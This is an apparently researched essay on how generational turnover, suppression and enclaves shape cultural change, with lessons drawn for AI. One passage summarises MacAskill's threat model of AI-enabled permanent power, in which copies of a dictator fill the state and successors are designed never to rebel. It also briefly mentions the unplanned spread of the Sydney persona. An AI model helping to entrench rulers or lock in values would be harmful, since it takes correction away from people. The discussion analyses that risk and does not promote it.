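Americans changed their views of same-sex marriage much faster than generational replacement alone could explain. Support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup (2026). If there were equal numbers of adults at every age, 43% of the adult population would be replaced over those 26 years. Even if every new adult had supported same-sex marriage and the people who died had supported it at the 1996 rate, support would have risen by only about 32 points, rather than the actual 44. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, also say that opinion changed too quickly for generational replacement to be the only cause.

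*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) uses the General Social Survey to estimate how much cohort replacement and change within cohorts each contributed to changes in acceptance of same-sex relationships. Acceptance barely rose between 1973 and 1991 because a fall of 4.6 points within cohorts almost canceled out the 4.8 points that replacement added. From 2002 to 2018, change within cohorts added 21 points and replacement about 8. The estimates do not fully separate the causes, since change within a cohort could come from aging or from events.

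Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting changes of mind on all six of their questions about gay rights. Views on legalizing marijuana shifted a great deal too, but mainly through cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people reconsidered gay rights because the issue was prominent and political leaders, including President Obama, had changed their public positions. Adults may therefore quickly revise their opinions of AI itself, which people argue about constantly. A gradual AI-driven change in something nobody debates, such as how people console a friend, is less likely to prompt them to reconsider.

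Later surveys show that support for same-sex marriage can also fall. In Gallup's polling, it was still 71% in 2023 but fell to 65% in 2026. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) attributes the drop to Republicans. Generational turnover would replace only about 5% of adults in three years, so unless sampling error explains most of the drop, many people must have changed their minds.

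PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) compares age groups in 2015 and 2025:

| Age | Support in 2015 | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 71% | 67% |
| 30 to 49 | 56% | 68% |
| 50 to 64 | 48% | 63% |
| 65 and over | 41% | 61% |

People over 65 in 2025 were over 55 in 2015, when support was at most 48% in each of the two oldest groups. Unless supporters lived much longer than opponents, a rise to 61% means that many older people changed their minds. The youngest group in 2025 is made up almost entirely of different people from the youngest group in 2015, and is slightly less supportive.

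The gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 30 points to 6. In the condolence-letter example, a 60-point gap moved the average by one point a year, so a 6-point gap would move it by only a tenth of a point a year. On PRRI's figures, turnover no longer raises support much. Gallup's latest poll shows a much wider gap between young and old, but it interviewed 1,001 people, while PRRI interviewed more than 22,000.

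### New novelists and dead scientists

New generations also change what a culture produces. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues examined 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (2022). They found that the author's year of birth explained 54.7% of the variation associated with time better than the year of publication did. Authors do change how they write, but much more slowly as they get older.

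*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* studied the topics of more than 23,000 books and also found that turnover among authors mattered more than change by individual authors. The arrival of new authors had almost twice the effect of the departure of older ones, though in simulations this difference came from the unequal lengths of authors' careers.

The titles of that study and a similar one about science allude to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The evidence that older scientists resist revolutionary theories more than younger ones is weak. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the related idea that a leading scientist's death changes who works in a field. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still doing research, and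 compared those scientists' narrow fields with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a scientist died, publications by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while those by other researchers rose by 8.6%. There were many more other researchers, and within five years their extra papers made up for the collaborators' decline. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. It came from papers that cited no earlier work in the field, which suggests that newcomers were bringing in ideas from elsewhere.

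The scientists who died had rarely held positions that would have let them block rivals' grants or papers. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a famous figure had kept outsiders away. Close collaborators, particularly those who influenced funding or publication, could still discourage newcomers after the death. The study shows that one person can hold back change in a field without persuading anyone, but it covers only biomedical research, and losing a leader is different from the gradual replacement of a population.

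### When the last witnesses die

The decline in the collaborators' work shows that turnover removes valuable people as well as obstacles. Some of what they lost may have been tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practicing with others and that is hard to write down.

In the condolence-letter example, half of all adults in year 30 grew up with the old practice, so a 20-year-old who wants to revive it can ask one of them. In year 59, a 20-year-old would have to find a 77-year-old. After that, nobody could say from experience how people wrote and received such letters when almost everyone wrote their own. The practice might survive, because a fifth of the younger cohorts still hold the old view, but they learned it as a minority custom and may not know what has changed.

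The same calculation gives a rough timetable for AI. If adults live to 78 and every age is equally common, then by 2052 half of all adults will have turned 18 after ChatGPT's release, and the last people who were already adults at its release will reach 78 in 2082. Many of them will live longer, but memory fades, and people who have used chatbots for decades may misremember what working without them was like. School bans on AI, if they lasted long enough, could produce younger people who remember learning without it.

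### Children who grow up with AI

About 3 in 10 American teenagers use chatbots daily, as Jungco reports, compared with 24% of adults. In Pew Research Center's survey of people aged 13 to 17, 57% had used chatbots to look for information, 47% for fun and about one in five to get news. The share using them for schoolwork appears to have doubled, from 26% in 2024 to 54%, but The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) notes that the earlier survey asked only about ChatGPT.

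Growing up with AI has not made young people uniformly enthusiastic about it. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports on a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, a group that roughly matches Generation Z. The earlier figures come from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026):

| Feeling about AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |

Turnover can explain at most about 6 points of the 14-point fall in excitement, because new people can replace in one year at most one-sixteenth of a group that spans sixteen ages. Most of the fall was probably a period effect, which later events could reverse.

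The difference between older and younger members of Generation Z is harder to interpret. The oldest are the angriest, and Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that AI is dimming prospects for entry-level workers. The anger would be an age effect if each group felt it when it reached the job market. It could also be a cohort effect, because a 29-year-old in 2026 was about 25 when ChatGPT came out and had probably finished school without it. K-12 Dive reports a similar difference in opinions about education. Among Gen Z adults, 83% think AI tools designed to complete tasks quickly are likely to make learning harder, compared with 74% of school students.

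A survey in 2036 could help distinguish the two explanations. If today's 15-year-olds had become angrier by age 25 while today's 29-year-olds had calmed down, an age effect would be more likely. If the older group were still the angriest, that would suggest a cohort effect, provided no new event had affected one group more than the other. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Hrynowski also sees a possible link between distrust of AI and the warnings about social media that many respondents heard as they came of age. If he is right, some of that distrust could last, since people often keep views they form when young.

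The surveys give little support to the prediction that people will feel fine about losing influence to AI, although their questions are about AI in general and they cover only its first few years. They also show that people keep using technology they distrust. The share of Generation Z using AI at least weekly still rose by 4 points, to 51%, according to the Walton Family Foundation, which helped commission the survey. Habits that schools and employers reinforce may outlast the anger. Younger teenagers may also turn out differently. Nearly 4 in 10 of those in Pew's survey expect AI to affect them positively over the next two decades, according to Courthouse News Service's *Survey* (2026).

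### Could AI end generational turnover?

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could stop generational turnover from acting as a corrective. AI might speed up biological research enough to let people live indefinitely. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

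Immortality alone would slow turnover without stopping it. If nobody in the condolence-letter example died, but 18-year-olds kept arriving at the same rate and only 20% of them held the old view, support would still fall to 50% after 60 years and to 35% after 180. Copies of Stalin would be harder to dilute, because they would hold all the positions of power and could decide what newcomers were allowed to do. Azoulay and colleagues' results suggest that even much milder dominance can keep newcomers away.

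MacAskill also argues that people could choose their successors' values. He expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers could set, and he thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then have no need to spy on citizens, who could be designed never to rebel. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might each pass on the values of their time. Moral progress could then stop, if it depends on new people reconsidering old questions. In the example, if the designers ensured that 80% of newcomers held the old view, support would stay at 80% however many generations passed.

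Today's AI systems don't last long. If developers replaced their models every four months, 180 generations of models would pass in the 60 years it takes to replace all the adults in the example. This counts against the idea that AI is already preserving one fixed set of values. But it doesn't refute the argument about designed successors, because a new model can be similar to the last one. The same company may train both on much of the same text and for the same purposes.

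Control over successors has so far been imperfect, as the unplanned spread of the Sydney persona showed. Stored copies of old models could help someone enforce old values, as in MacAskill's example of an AI that upholds a constitution, but they could also let people consult or restore a model from before an unwelcome change.

Replacing one human generation with the next works as a corrective because millions of families, schools and friendships shape each new generation without coordination. But a handful of companies decide what the next AI models will be like. They can correct a bad tendency in their models within months, which no human generation can do, but only if they recognize it as bad and have a reason to change it. If people born after 2022 learn much of what they know from those models, the companies' choices will also influence how much each human generation differs from the last.

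## Historical evidence: religions and traditions after state suppression

Governments have also tried to decide what each new generation would believe. In the twentieth century, communist states closed places of worship, taught atheism in schools and punished believers. Most of these campaigns later ended, so researchers can compare belief before, during and after them. They call such episodes natural experiments because no researcher arranged who was exposed to the pressure and who was spared.

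A weakness of the comparison with AI is that persecution makes people resentful and convenience mostly doesn't, so the return of a persecuted religion is poor evidence that people would go back to something they had given up willingly. The cases are better evidence about what a tradition needs to recover once suppression stops.

### Soviet Russia

The League of Militant Atheists, a state-backed organization, planned to secularize the Soviet Union completely by 1937. Its leader, Emelian Yaroslavsky, added a question about religion to that year's census to show the League's progress. *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (Froese, 2004) reports that just over 56% of people said they were believers. Nearly everyone in the same territory had been a believer in 1900, but Yaroslavsky and Stalin still regarded the result as a failure. The true share of believers in 1937 was probably higher, because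 admitting to faith could be dangerous.

Public worship declined much further than belief. Russia had 54,000 Orthodox churches in 1914 and 4,200 in 1941. Stalin relaxed the campaign against religion during the Second World War, and the number rose to 16,000, but by 1966 it had fallen to 7,500. Russians surveyed in 1990 about their childhoods gave answers implying that only 4% of parents attended church in 1970, and that only half of those families took their children. In Western Europe, children have attended at least as often as their parents, so Russian parents presumably kept their children away to protect them.

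Soviet-era surveys of religious belief are hard to trust. In the late 1960s, Soviet researchers questioned 60,000 people in the Voronezh region and classed 22% as religious, while religious groups estimated that about half of the Soviet population was. Froese doubts the lower figure because the survey also classed 12% of the sample as "active atheists." Twelve percent of the Soviet population would have been about 29 million people, but the official atheist society had only 1.8 million members.

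Religion revived when the restrictions eased. Froese (2004) estimates in *After Atheism* that about 100 million people across the former Soviet Union joined religious groups for the first time. In 1991 about two-thirds of Russians claimed no religious affiliation. By the time Zubovich reviewed a 2018 history of Soviet atheism in *Russia's Journey from Orthodoxy to Atheism, and Back Again*, 71% identified as Orthodox. Generational turnover alone cannot explain a change this large. As in the condolence-letter example, thirty years would replace only about half of all adults. Even if every new adult were Orthodox and everyone else kept to their 1991 answer, the share would reach only about 67%. Many adults must have changed their answer, whether because they had previously hidden their faith, had become religious, or had come to see Orthodoxy as part of being Russian.

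The campaign failed partly because it made enemies. Freeze (2012) argues in *Subversive Atheism* that early Soviet policy even enabled a religious upsurge in the 1920s. Froese (2008) recounts in *Dreams of Secularization* that Yaroslavsky told Stalin religion was like a nail, which goes in deeper the harder one hits it. The alternative the campaign offered was also unpersuasive. Posters told peasants to choose between the cross and the tractor, but some peasants fixed crosses to their tractors, and priests held thanksgiving services when the machines arrived. They saw no conflict between a useful technology and their faith, which is a reason not to assume that AI will displace every practice it could replace.

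The religion that survived differed from the old one. By one estimate, the Orthodox share of Russians fell from 76% to 28% between 1900 and 1970, while the share belonging to other Christian groups, excluding Roman Catholics, rose from 11% to 31%. The estimate includes secret believers, whom nobody could count accurately. But Froese plausibly attributes the pattern to small sects having learned to live with persecution under the tsars. They disguised Sunday schools as birthday parties and youth meetings as choir practices with a long meditation in the middle. The Orthodox Church had depended on the state for two centuries and had less experience managing without it.

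### East Germany

East Germany was under communist rule for only forty years, yet religion did not recover there. *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?* (Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf, 2020) compares East Germany with West Germany, where churches kept their legal privileges and state schools taught religion. Before 1945, people had left the church at very similar rates in the two regions.

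| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| West Germans with no religion | 3.7% (1950) | 11% to 12% (1990) |
| East Germans with no religion | 7.6% (1950) | 69.3% (1990) |
| East German babies baptized | 85.8% (1950) | 28.3% (1970) |
| East German 14-year-olds in the *Jugendweihe* | Under 1% (1953) | 99% (1960) |

The *Jugendweihe*, or "youth consecration," was a secular coming-of-age ceremony held at the same age and time of year as Protestant confirmation, after a year of classes. Teenagers pledged allegiance to the state and received a book, and adults then began to address them formally. Taking part was voluntary in theory, but those who refused could face public ridicule and lose the chance of a university place. Most families gave way under heavy pressure in 1958, and confirmations dropped from around 80% of teenagers at the start of the decade to 33%.

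Even religious parents in East Germany had a reason to comply with the state, because their children's prospects depended on it. Once parents stopped teaching religion at home, the change sustained itself, since their children had little religion to pass on. By 1992, 32% of East Germans born in the 1940s said they had never had a religion, compared with 77% of those born in the 1960s.

The region then gained freedom of religion and close contact with a more religious West. Baptisms rose slightly for a while, but more people left the churches just after the regime fell than at any time under it, mainly to avoid church tax. Grossbolting describes a settled culture of non-membership that spans three generations and includes 67% of the population. Müller and Porada identify lifelong non-membership as the region's prevailing pattern in *Towards a Society of Stable Nones*.

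The ceremony introduced to replace confirmation outlasted the East German state, which had promoted it. More than 60% of East German teenagers were taking part voluntarily in 1999, although *Eastern Germany's declining secular rituals* (Cimino, 2006) reports that participation fell by half or more in some areas in 2005. The practice began under pressure but had become a family tradition. Resentment may also have helped it survive, since many East Germans felt that the West had taken them over and some saw the churches as Western institutions.

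The state may not have caused all of this. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) point out in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that the two regions already differed before the war, and that about a fifth of the East's population, who were not typical of the rest, fled before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But Stolz and colleagues calculate that even if every emigrant had been religious, this emigration would have raised the share of East Germans without a religion by only 1.7 percentage points. The share actually rose by 17.6 points over those years.

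The other objection is that religion was already declining and the regime only sped this up. Wohlrab-Sahr criticizes this view for treating secularization as automatic. The West German figures support her criticism, since the change there was far smaller over four decades without such pressure. They do not rule out that the West will eventually reach the same point.

Stolz and colleagues offer four tentative reasons why suppression worked better in East Germany than in countries such as Poland:

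- Most East Germans were Protestants, who on average practice less and identify less strongly with their church than Catholics do.
- The state was systematic and gradual, and avoided creating martyrs. A relatively successful economy also made its rule easier to accept.
- After Nazism, churches could not present themselves as guardians of the nation, as they could in Poland or Russia.
- The Nazi government had already put the churches under pressure.

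With so few countries to compare, nobody can tell how much each reason contributed.

### How long political attitudes last

German reunification also let economists study whether a regime's political ideas outlast it. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (working paper 2005, final version 2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a large survey that followed the same households over time. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said whether the state or private citizens should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. East Germans favored the state more, especially the older ones, who had lived under communism longest. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, about a third of the difference arose because the East had become poorer and now gained from redistribution.

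The gap narrowed from the first survey to the second. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at the same pace it would close in one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years.

That forecast now looks too optimistic. When the survey questions were repeated in 2017, the gap had almost stopped narrowing on most of them. On care for the sick, for example, East Germans were still 9.8 percentage points more likely to favor the state, and the gap had shrunk by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close. The same calculation gives 144 years for security in old age and 208 for people who need care, but only 8 for unemployment. These figures mainly show that extending a short trend is unreliable, whether to forecast that AI's effects will be permanent or that they will soon fade.

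After 2002, the gap between East and West Germans narrowed mostly through generational turnover. On unemployment, it fell by 6.8 points in the whole sample but by only half a point among people who had answered all three surveys. West Germans had also moved toward favoring the state, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that East Germans had returned to an earlier outlook.

Families seem to have passed on some of these attitudes. Among fewer than 900 people born in the 1990s, after the Wall fell, those with an East German parent leaned further toward the state on all five questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the East made no clear difference once researchers accounted for their parents.

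China was a harsher test of what families can preserve. The communist government took land from the old elite after 1949, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 closed off much of their children's education. The economists Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror, David Yang, Yang You and Weihong Zeng combined archival records with modern surveys and found that the elite's grandchildren again had higher incomes and more schooling than other people. They attribute this partly to skills and values passed on at home, and partly to surviving kinship networks. But families had a strong reason to pass on habits that helped their children get ahead. They may do less to preserve a practice that brings no advantage, especially if an AI system offers an easier substitute.

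### The Cathars

The crusade of 1209 and later the Inquisition destroyed the Cathars, whose history shows how a tradition can lose the last person able to pass it on. The Cathars' central rite, the *consolamentum*, was a laying-on of hands that believers hoped to receive before they died. Only someone who had received it and kept its strict rules could give it to others, so the religion depended on an unbroken line of people.

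Cathars abroad continued to pass on their rite for a time. Around 1300 the notary Pierre Autier, who had received it in Italy, returned to southern France and revived the faith there. The authorities burned him in 1310. In 1321 they burned Guillaume Bélibaste, the last known person in the region who could give the rite. Inquisitors were also breaking up the communities in Italy during this period. The words of the ceremony survive in manuscript, but by the Cathars' own rules it would not count if performed today, because only someone who had received the rite could give it.

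Russian Orthodoxy also depends on a chain of ordination, since only bishops can ordain priests. The Soviet state controlled the seminaries and recruited some of the clergy as informers, but it never abolished the church completely, and even the compromised church continued to ordain priests.

### What separated recovery from loss

| | Length of suppression | Teaching at home | Who could still teach openly at the end | Outcome |
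|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Russia | About 70 years | Some, often in secret | A state-controlled church and small sects | Affiliation returned, partly in new forms |
| East Germany | 40 years | Mostly stopped | Legal churches, with larger ones in the West | Little recovery |
| Cathars | About 110 years | Secret, for several generations | Nobody | Extinct |

A short ban makes recovery easier, but length alone does not explain the outcomes. Albania outlawed all religious practice in 1967 and lifted the ban in 1990, when many people who had worshipped as adults were still alive. The Cultural Revolution lasted only ten years, so many Chinese monks and priests outlived it. But religion recovered in Russia and not in East Germany, even though communist rule lasted much longer in Russia. A Russian who was 18 at the revolution would have been 92 when the Soviet Union dissolved, so hardly anyone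 could describe adult religious life before communism. An East German who was 18 in 1949 was only 58 when the Wall fell. Japan's hidden Christians kept their faith through more than two centuries of suppression.

East Germany also had surviving clergy, open churches and millions of believers in the West, but these were not enough to revive religion there. Surviving teachers are probably essential for a tradition with a strict line of succession, as the Cathars' fate suggests, but they cannot help much if hardly anyone comes to learn.

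Teaching at home matters so much because its effects compound across generations. Suppose 90% of a country is religious, two generations grow up under a ban, and nobody converts from outside. If religious parents pass their faith to 80% of their children, about 58% of the second generation will be religious, compared with only 8% if they pass it to 30%. After that, even perfect teaching by the remaining believers would only hold the share at 8%, and any recovery would have to come from converts.

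National identity may have drawn converts to the Orthodox Church in Russia, as it could not for churches in East Germany. But a religion revived this way can differ from the one that was suppressed. Someone who becomes Orthodox to feel more Russian may rarely attend a service. The revival reversed much of communism's effect on religious affiliation, but it would be a weaker case of recovery if the standard were regular worship or knowledge of doctrine.

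People raised without religion may not feel that anything is missing. In a nationwide German survey by Pickel, Hörsch and colleagues (2024), 55% agreed that religious questions were meaningless to them. Most of these people also agreed with at least one more critical statement, such as that religion does more harm than good. Many of them would see religion's decline as progress, even if their great-grandparents would have disagreed.

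### From coercion to convenience

The resentment that helped religion survive in Russia would do much less to protect traditions from AI-driven change. Nobody is persecuted for writing letters by hand, so a person who stops has no reason to keep practicing in secret. When Soviet rule ended, some of the apparent religious revival was people admitting what they already believed. If people gave up a skill because an AI system did it better, there would be no similar group who had secretly kept it.

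In other ways convenience is less destructive than persecution. It does not kill teachers, burn manuscripts or stop enthusiasts from meeting. A minority who want to keep a practice can usually do so openly, unlike the Cathars or Soviet believers.

The closest parallels to AI-driven cultural change are cases where the state combined pressure with an attractive substitute. In Soviet Estonia, a summer celebration for young people grew from 36 participants in 1957 to 7,000 in 1961, while church confirmations fell from 10,000 to 2,730, according to Froese. East German parents gave up religious teaching for the sake of their children's careers. Similarly, a parent today who values learning to write without AI might still let a child rely on an AI writing assistant, without any threat from officials, because schools and employers reward the results.

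All the recoveries also followed the fall or retreat of the government responsible. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that rulers with advanced AI might never fall, and that a single dominant power would face no interference from other countries. If he is right, the past century's revivals would be a poor guide to how long suppression could last. A cultural change that came from millions of people's choices would not end with a government's fall either, because no government would be responsible for it.

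West Germany may therefore be a better guide to the effects of AI than the countries that persecuted believers. Its share of people without a religion tripled between 1950 and 1990, although the state supported the churches. Stolz and colleagues test a model by the sociologist David Voas in which each generation passes on a little less religion than it received. Over about two centuries, people move from religious commitment to a vague attachment and then lose interest. The model correctly classified 91% of West Germans as religious, secular or in between, but only 68% of East Germans, its worst result for any country. No survey has lasted two centuries, so researchers pieced together this decline by comparing people of different ages in different countries. Voas notes that religion seems to level off rather than disappear, which would leave a minority from whom others could learn it.

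## Historical evidence: communities that kept old practices alive

A minority that keeps a practice alive gives everyone else a chance to relearn it. Similarly, many species that vanished from most of Europe during the last ice age survived in scattered refuges, mainly in the south, and spread north again when the ice retreated. Barthel, Crumley and Svedin (2013) extend this idea to farming in *Bio-cultural refugia*. They argue that a seed bank such as the one on Svalbard cannot secure the food supply by itself, because somebody also has to know how to grow each crop in a particular place. Some farming communities still keep both the seeds and that knowledge.

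A population or practice that survives in a refuge may not spread again. *Pan‐European phylogeography of the European roe deer (Capreolus capreolus)* distinguishes 14 genetic groups of roe deer. Seven of them did most of the recolonizing, while the others spread only weakly or probably stayed where they were. For enclaves, keeping an old practice alive can conflict with returning it to the wider society, since barriers that block outside influence also keep out people who might want to learn.

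### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group now almost entirely in North America, drive horse-drawn buggies and do not own cars. They do use some modern technology, though outsiders often assume they reject all of it. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes an Amish opponent of cell phones who holds patents and runs a shop full of advanced machine tools.

Each Amish church district, a congregation of some 20 to 40 households, decides its own rules. Twice a year, before communion, its members review the *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for them, but he can postpone a question or ignore a change that is gradually spreading. The existing rules often don't cover new devices, so people may use one for months or years before the district accepts it or asks them to give it up.

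Members care less about whether a device saves work than about how it affects families and neighbors. This explains some rules that look inconsistent. A man may hire a driver but not own a car, because someone who has to ask for a ride still depends on other people. The rules are strictest in schools, which have little more than a clock, a stove and a water pump, and loosest on building sites far from home.

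The Amish have also reversed decisions about technology. Households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, quarreled over gossip that spread on the lines, and together disconnected the phones in 1910. Families later shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Builders began using cell phones in the 1990s, and Nolt thinks these would probably have been widely accepted if they had not gained internet access. In 2015 he found districts where people had replaced cell phones with a bulky wireless phone that carries calls but no texts or video.

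Few people could give up the phone on their own without losing touch with everyone else. Members of an Amish district avoid this problem by acting together, as Sweden's drivers did. The district can also enforce its decision. According to Elizabethtown College, members promise at baptism to obey the *Ordnung* and may face excommunication if they break that promise.

There were about 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. At five children per couple and 85% staying, 4.25 people replace every two parents, and the community could hold its size even if only 40% stayed, ignoring those who never have children. The Amish have been very successful at keeping their way of life, but very few outsiders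 join, and there is little sign that the Amish are bringing old practices back to the wider society.

### Amish users of AI

Some Amish have started to use AI. For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (New York Magazine, 2026), Erik German visited a congregation in Holmes County, Ohio, that bans smartphones and social media but allows filtered internet access. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells his story of a young man who called ChatGPT from his flip phone to research an excavating machine. A local historian estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and that under 10% of those have tried generative AI, which would be under 5% of the total.

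Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that Amish users keep AI almost entirely at work. One owner of a metal-fabrication company said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. The separation isn't complete, since one minister had ChatGPT help him write a valentine to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

AI may be harder for a district to judge than the telephone, which changed slowly, because a chatbot can gain new abilities between one communion service and the next without anyone buying a new device. Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026) doubts that people can judge AI products one at a time as quickly as they arrive, and suggests deciding about the whole category instead. That would be faster, but it would give up the Amish habit of separating useful features from harmful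 ones. Communities can disagree even about a limited device. The maker of a stripped-down computer for the Amish and similar groups told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells about 400 a year and that some communities have banned it.

### Japan's hidden Christians

Japan outlawed Christianity in 1614 and expelled most of the missionaries. *Secrecy and the Transmission of Tradition* (Nosco, 1993) reports that as many as 150,000 believers went underground. The last priest still working in the country probably died in 1644. The hidden Christians could continue without priests because any Catholic layperson may baptize in an emergency, whereas the Cathars' religion could not survive the loss of everyone qualified to give its central rite.

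They were also used to managing without them. At its height, the mission had about one priest for every 2,000 believers, and lay assistants had long taught, visited the sick and held funerals. The underground communities divided such work among several leaders whose duties overlapped, so that a single death would not destroy too much knowledge. Baptism survived with remarkable accuracy. Other practices changed a great deal, as Nosco and Harrington (1980), in *The Kakure Kirishitan and Their Place in Japan’s Religious Tradition*, describe:

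| What the missionaries taught | What it became |
|---|---|
| The Lord's Prayer, in Japanese | Nearly the same prayer |
| The Hail Mary, in Latin | Largely nonsense syllables, different in each region |
| The word for the Eucharist | In one prayer, a similar-sounding phrase meaning "eight days seven nights" |
| A rope whip for penance | A tool for curing the sick and driving out demons |
| The fifteen mysteries of the rosary | Pieces of wood that people drew as monthly fortunes |

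People copied words much more accurately when they understood them. They had joined Buddhist temples as a disguise because the law required membership, but over the generations many came to value the Buddhist rites too, and these became part of their religion. These changes make it hard to accept the claim in the Altoona Mirror's *‘A huge loss’* (2025) that their rituals have not changed since the sixteenth century.

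The state was less determined to enforce the ban than its length suggests. Nosco found no persecution of Christians between 1698 and 1789. An official who exposed a large community would have had to explain why nobody had noticed it before. One lord who was short of farmers invited settlers to his islands, and thousands of hidden Christians moved there without anyone exposing them.

In 1865 a small group of hidden Christians revealed themselves to a French priest in Nagasaki. Nosco thinks probably no more than half of the hidden Christians rejoined the Catholic Church, while Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT) says in *Kakure Kirishitan* that most did. Harrington estimates that about 35,000 refused. Catholic priests had told the hidden Christians to accept a new baptism and abandon their ancestors' Buddhist altars. After two centuries apart, the tradition had changed enough that the Catholic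 Church did not fully recognize it.

Those who stayed apart are now dying out. In one community on the island of Ikitsuki, only four men can still recite the old chants, and the youngest is 68. Young people have moved to the cities or lost interest. Under persecution, a careless member could have endangered the whole village, so everyone had a strong reason to stay loyal. Legal freedom removed that reason, and the group had no equivalent of Amish schools or church discipline to replace it.

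### The navigator who taught outsiders

Polynesians once crossed the Pacific without instruments, but by the 1970s Hawaiians had no navigator of their own who could do it. They found one, Mau Piailug, in Micronesia, thousands of miles to the west. He came from Satawal, an island too small to feed its roughly 600 people, so its navigators sailed out to fish. His grandfather began training him at age one by sitting him in tide pools to feel how the water moved.

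In 1976, Piailug guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* 2,300 miles from Hawaii to Tahiti. It was the first voyage on that route without instruments in more than 600 years, according to the Polynesian Voyaging Society's *Ku Holo Mau / Sail On, Sail Always, Sail Forever*. He had never sailed that far before, or south of the equator, where the North Star drops below the horizon. Adventure Journal's *Mau Piailug, One of the Last Wayfinders, Followed the Stars to Tahiti* reports that 17,000 people met the canoe.

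One voyage did not restore the skill, because only Piailug knew how to repeat it. After a crew member was lost at sea in 1978, a young Hawaiian named Nainoa Thompson asked Piailug for lessons. Piailug agreed, breaking with the custom of not teaching outsiders. He drew star paths in the sand and told Thompson to take notes, because an adult could not learn the way Piailug had. Some of the skill was tacit. To teach Thompson to read the swells, Piailug steered the boat at different angles to the waves until Thompson could remember how each angle felt.

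Thompson navigated to Tahiti himself in 1980, and the revival later spread across Polynesia. He had learned a Micronesian tradition and combined it with modern science, so Hawaiians recovered the ability they wanted, to make such voyages, but not exactly what their ancestors had known.

Meanwhile, the skill was declining in Micronesia, where motorboats had made it less necessary. By 1996 the region had five master navigators. The youngest, Piailug, was 64 and had trained no successor among his own people. But he told Thompson that he had "planted a seed in Hawai'i" and that his people could go there if they ever wanted to learn. In 2007 he held the first initiation ceremony for navigators in more than 50 years, according to ZME Science.

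The Hawaiians were lucky, because if they had become interested a generation later, they might have found nobody to teach them. Henrich tried to calculate how many learners are needed to sustain a skill indefinitely, but passing it on once took only a single expert who was willing to teach.

### What keeps an enclave going

The Amish way of life is protected by their own schools, a membership that requires sacrifice to join and to leave, work that supports them, many children and a tolerant state. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that American law exempts them from the military draft, social security and schooling up to age 16. The other cases show what can happen when some of these protections are missing. Satawal's navigators lost much of their economic role to the motorboat, and the hidden Christians could not keep their young people. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, were celibate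 and depended on converts and adopted children, and they dwindled from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful.

A community can also do without toleration if the state cannot reach it. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descend from people who fled the taxes, forced labor and wars of the lowland kingdoms. They moved their fields often and grew root crops that tax collectors could not easily find or seize. Scott says his account does not apply after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and modern communications brought the hills within the states' reach.

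None of this proves that all five conditions are necessary. Researchers mostly study enclaves that lasted long enough to attract attention, and failed ones may have had the same advantages. The list is still useful for asking how AI might affect communities that want to remain different:

| Condition | How AI could weaken it | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate schooling | Tutors bring in mainstream views | Tutors teach only what the community approves |
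| Costly membership | People break rules in private | Leaders can monitor members |
| An economic niche | Machines make similar goods for less | Small firms can manage paperwork without outside staff |
| Children or converts | Entertainment draws the young away | Newcomers can learn the language and customs faster |
| Toleration, or distance from the state | Surveillance exposes hidden groups | No obvious way |

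AI would most clearly affect a community's ability to hide its practices. Japanese officials could protect their careers by choosing not to recognize a statue of the Buddhist figure Kannon with a child as Mary. An automated system that compared thousands of households for unusual prayers and holidays would have no such reason to overlook evidence. A persecuted group would then depend much more on legal toleration.

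AI could help or hurt these enclaves economically. It could undercut Amish carpenters and builders, though some customers will pay more for things made by hand. If governments shared the wealth from AI with everyone, enclaves would not need to earn a living from outsiders. They would be more secure, but they would also have much less contact with the people who might one day want to learn from them.

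### Hanson's forecast

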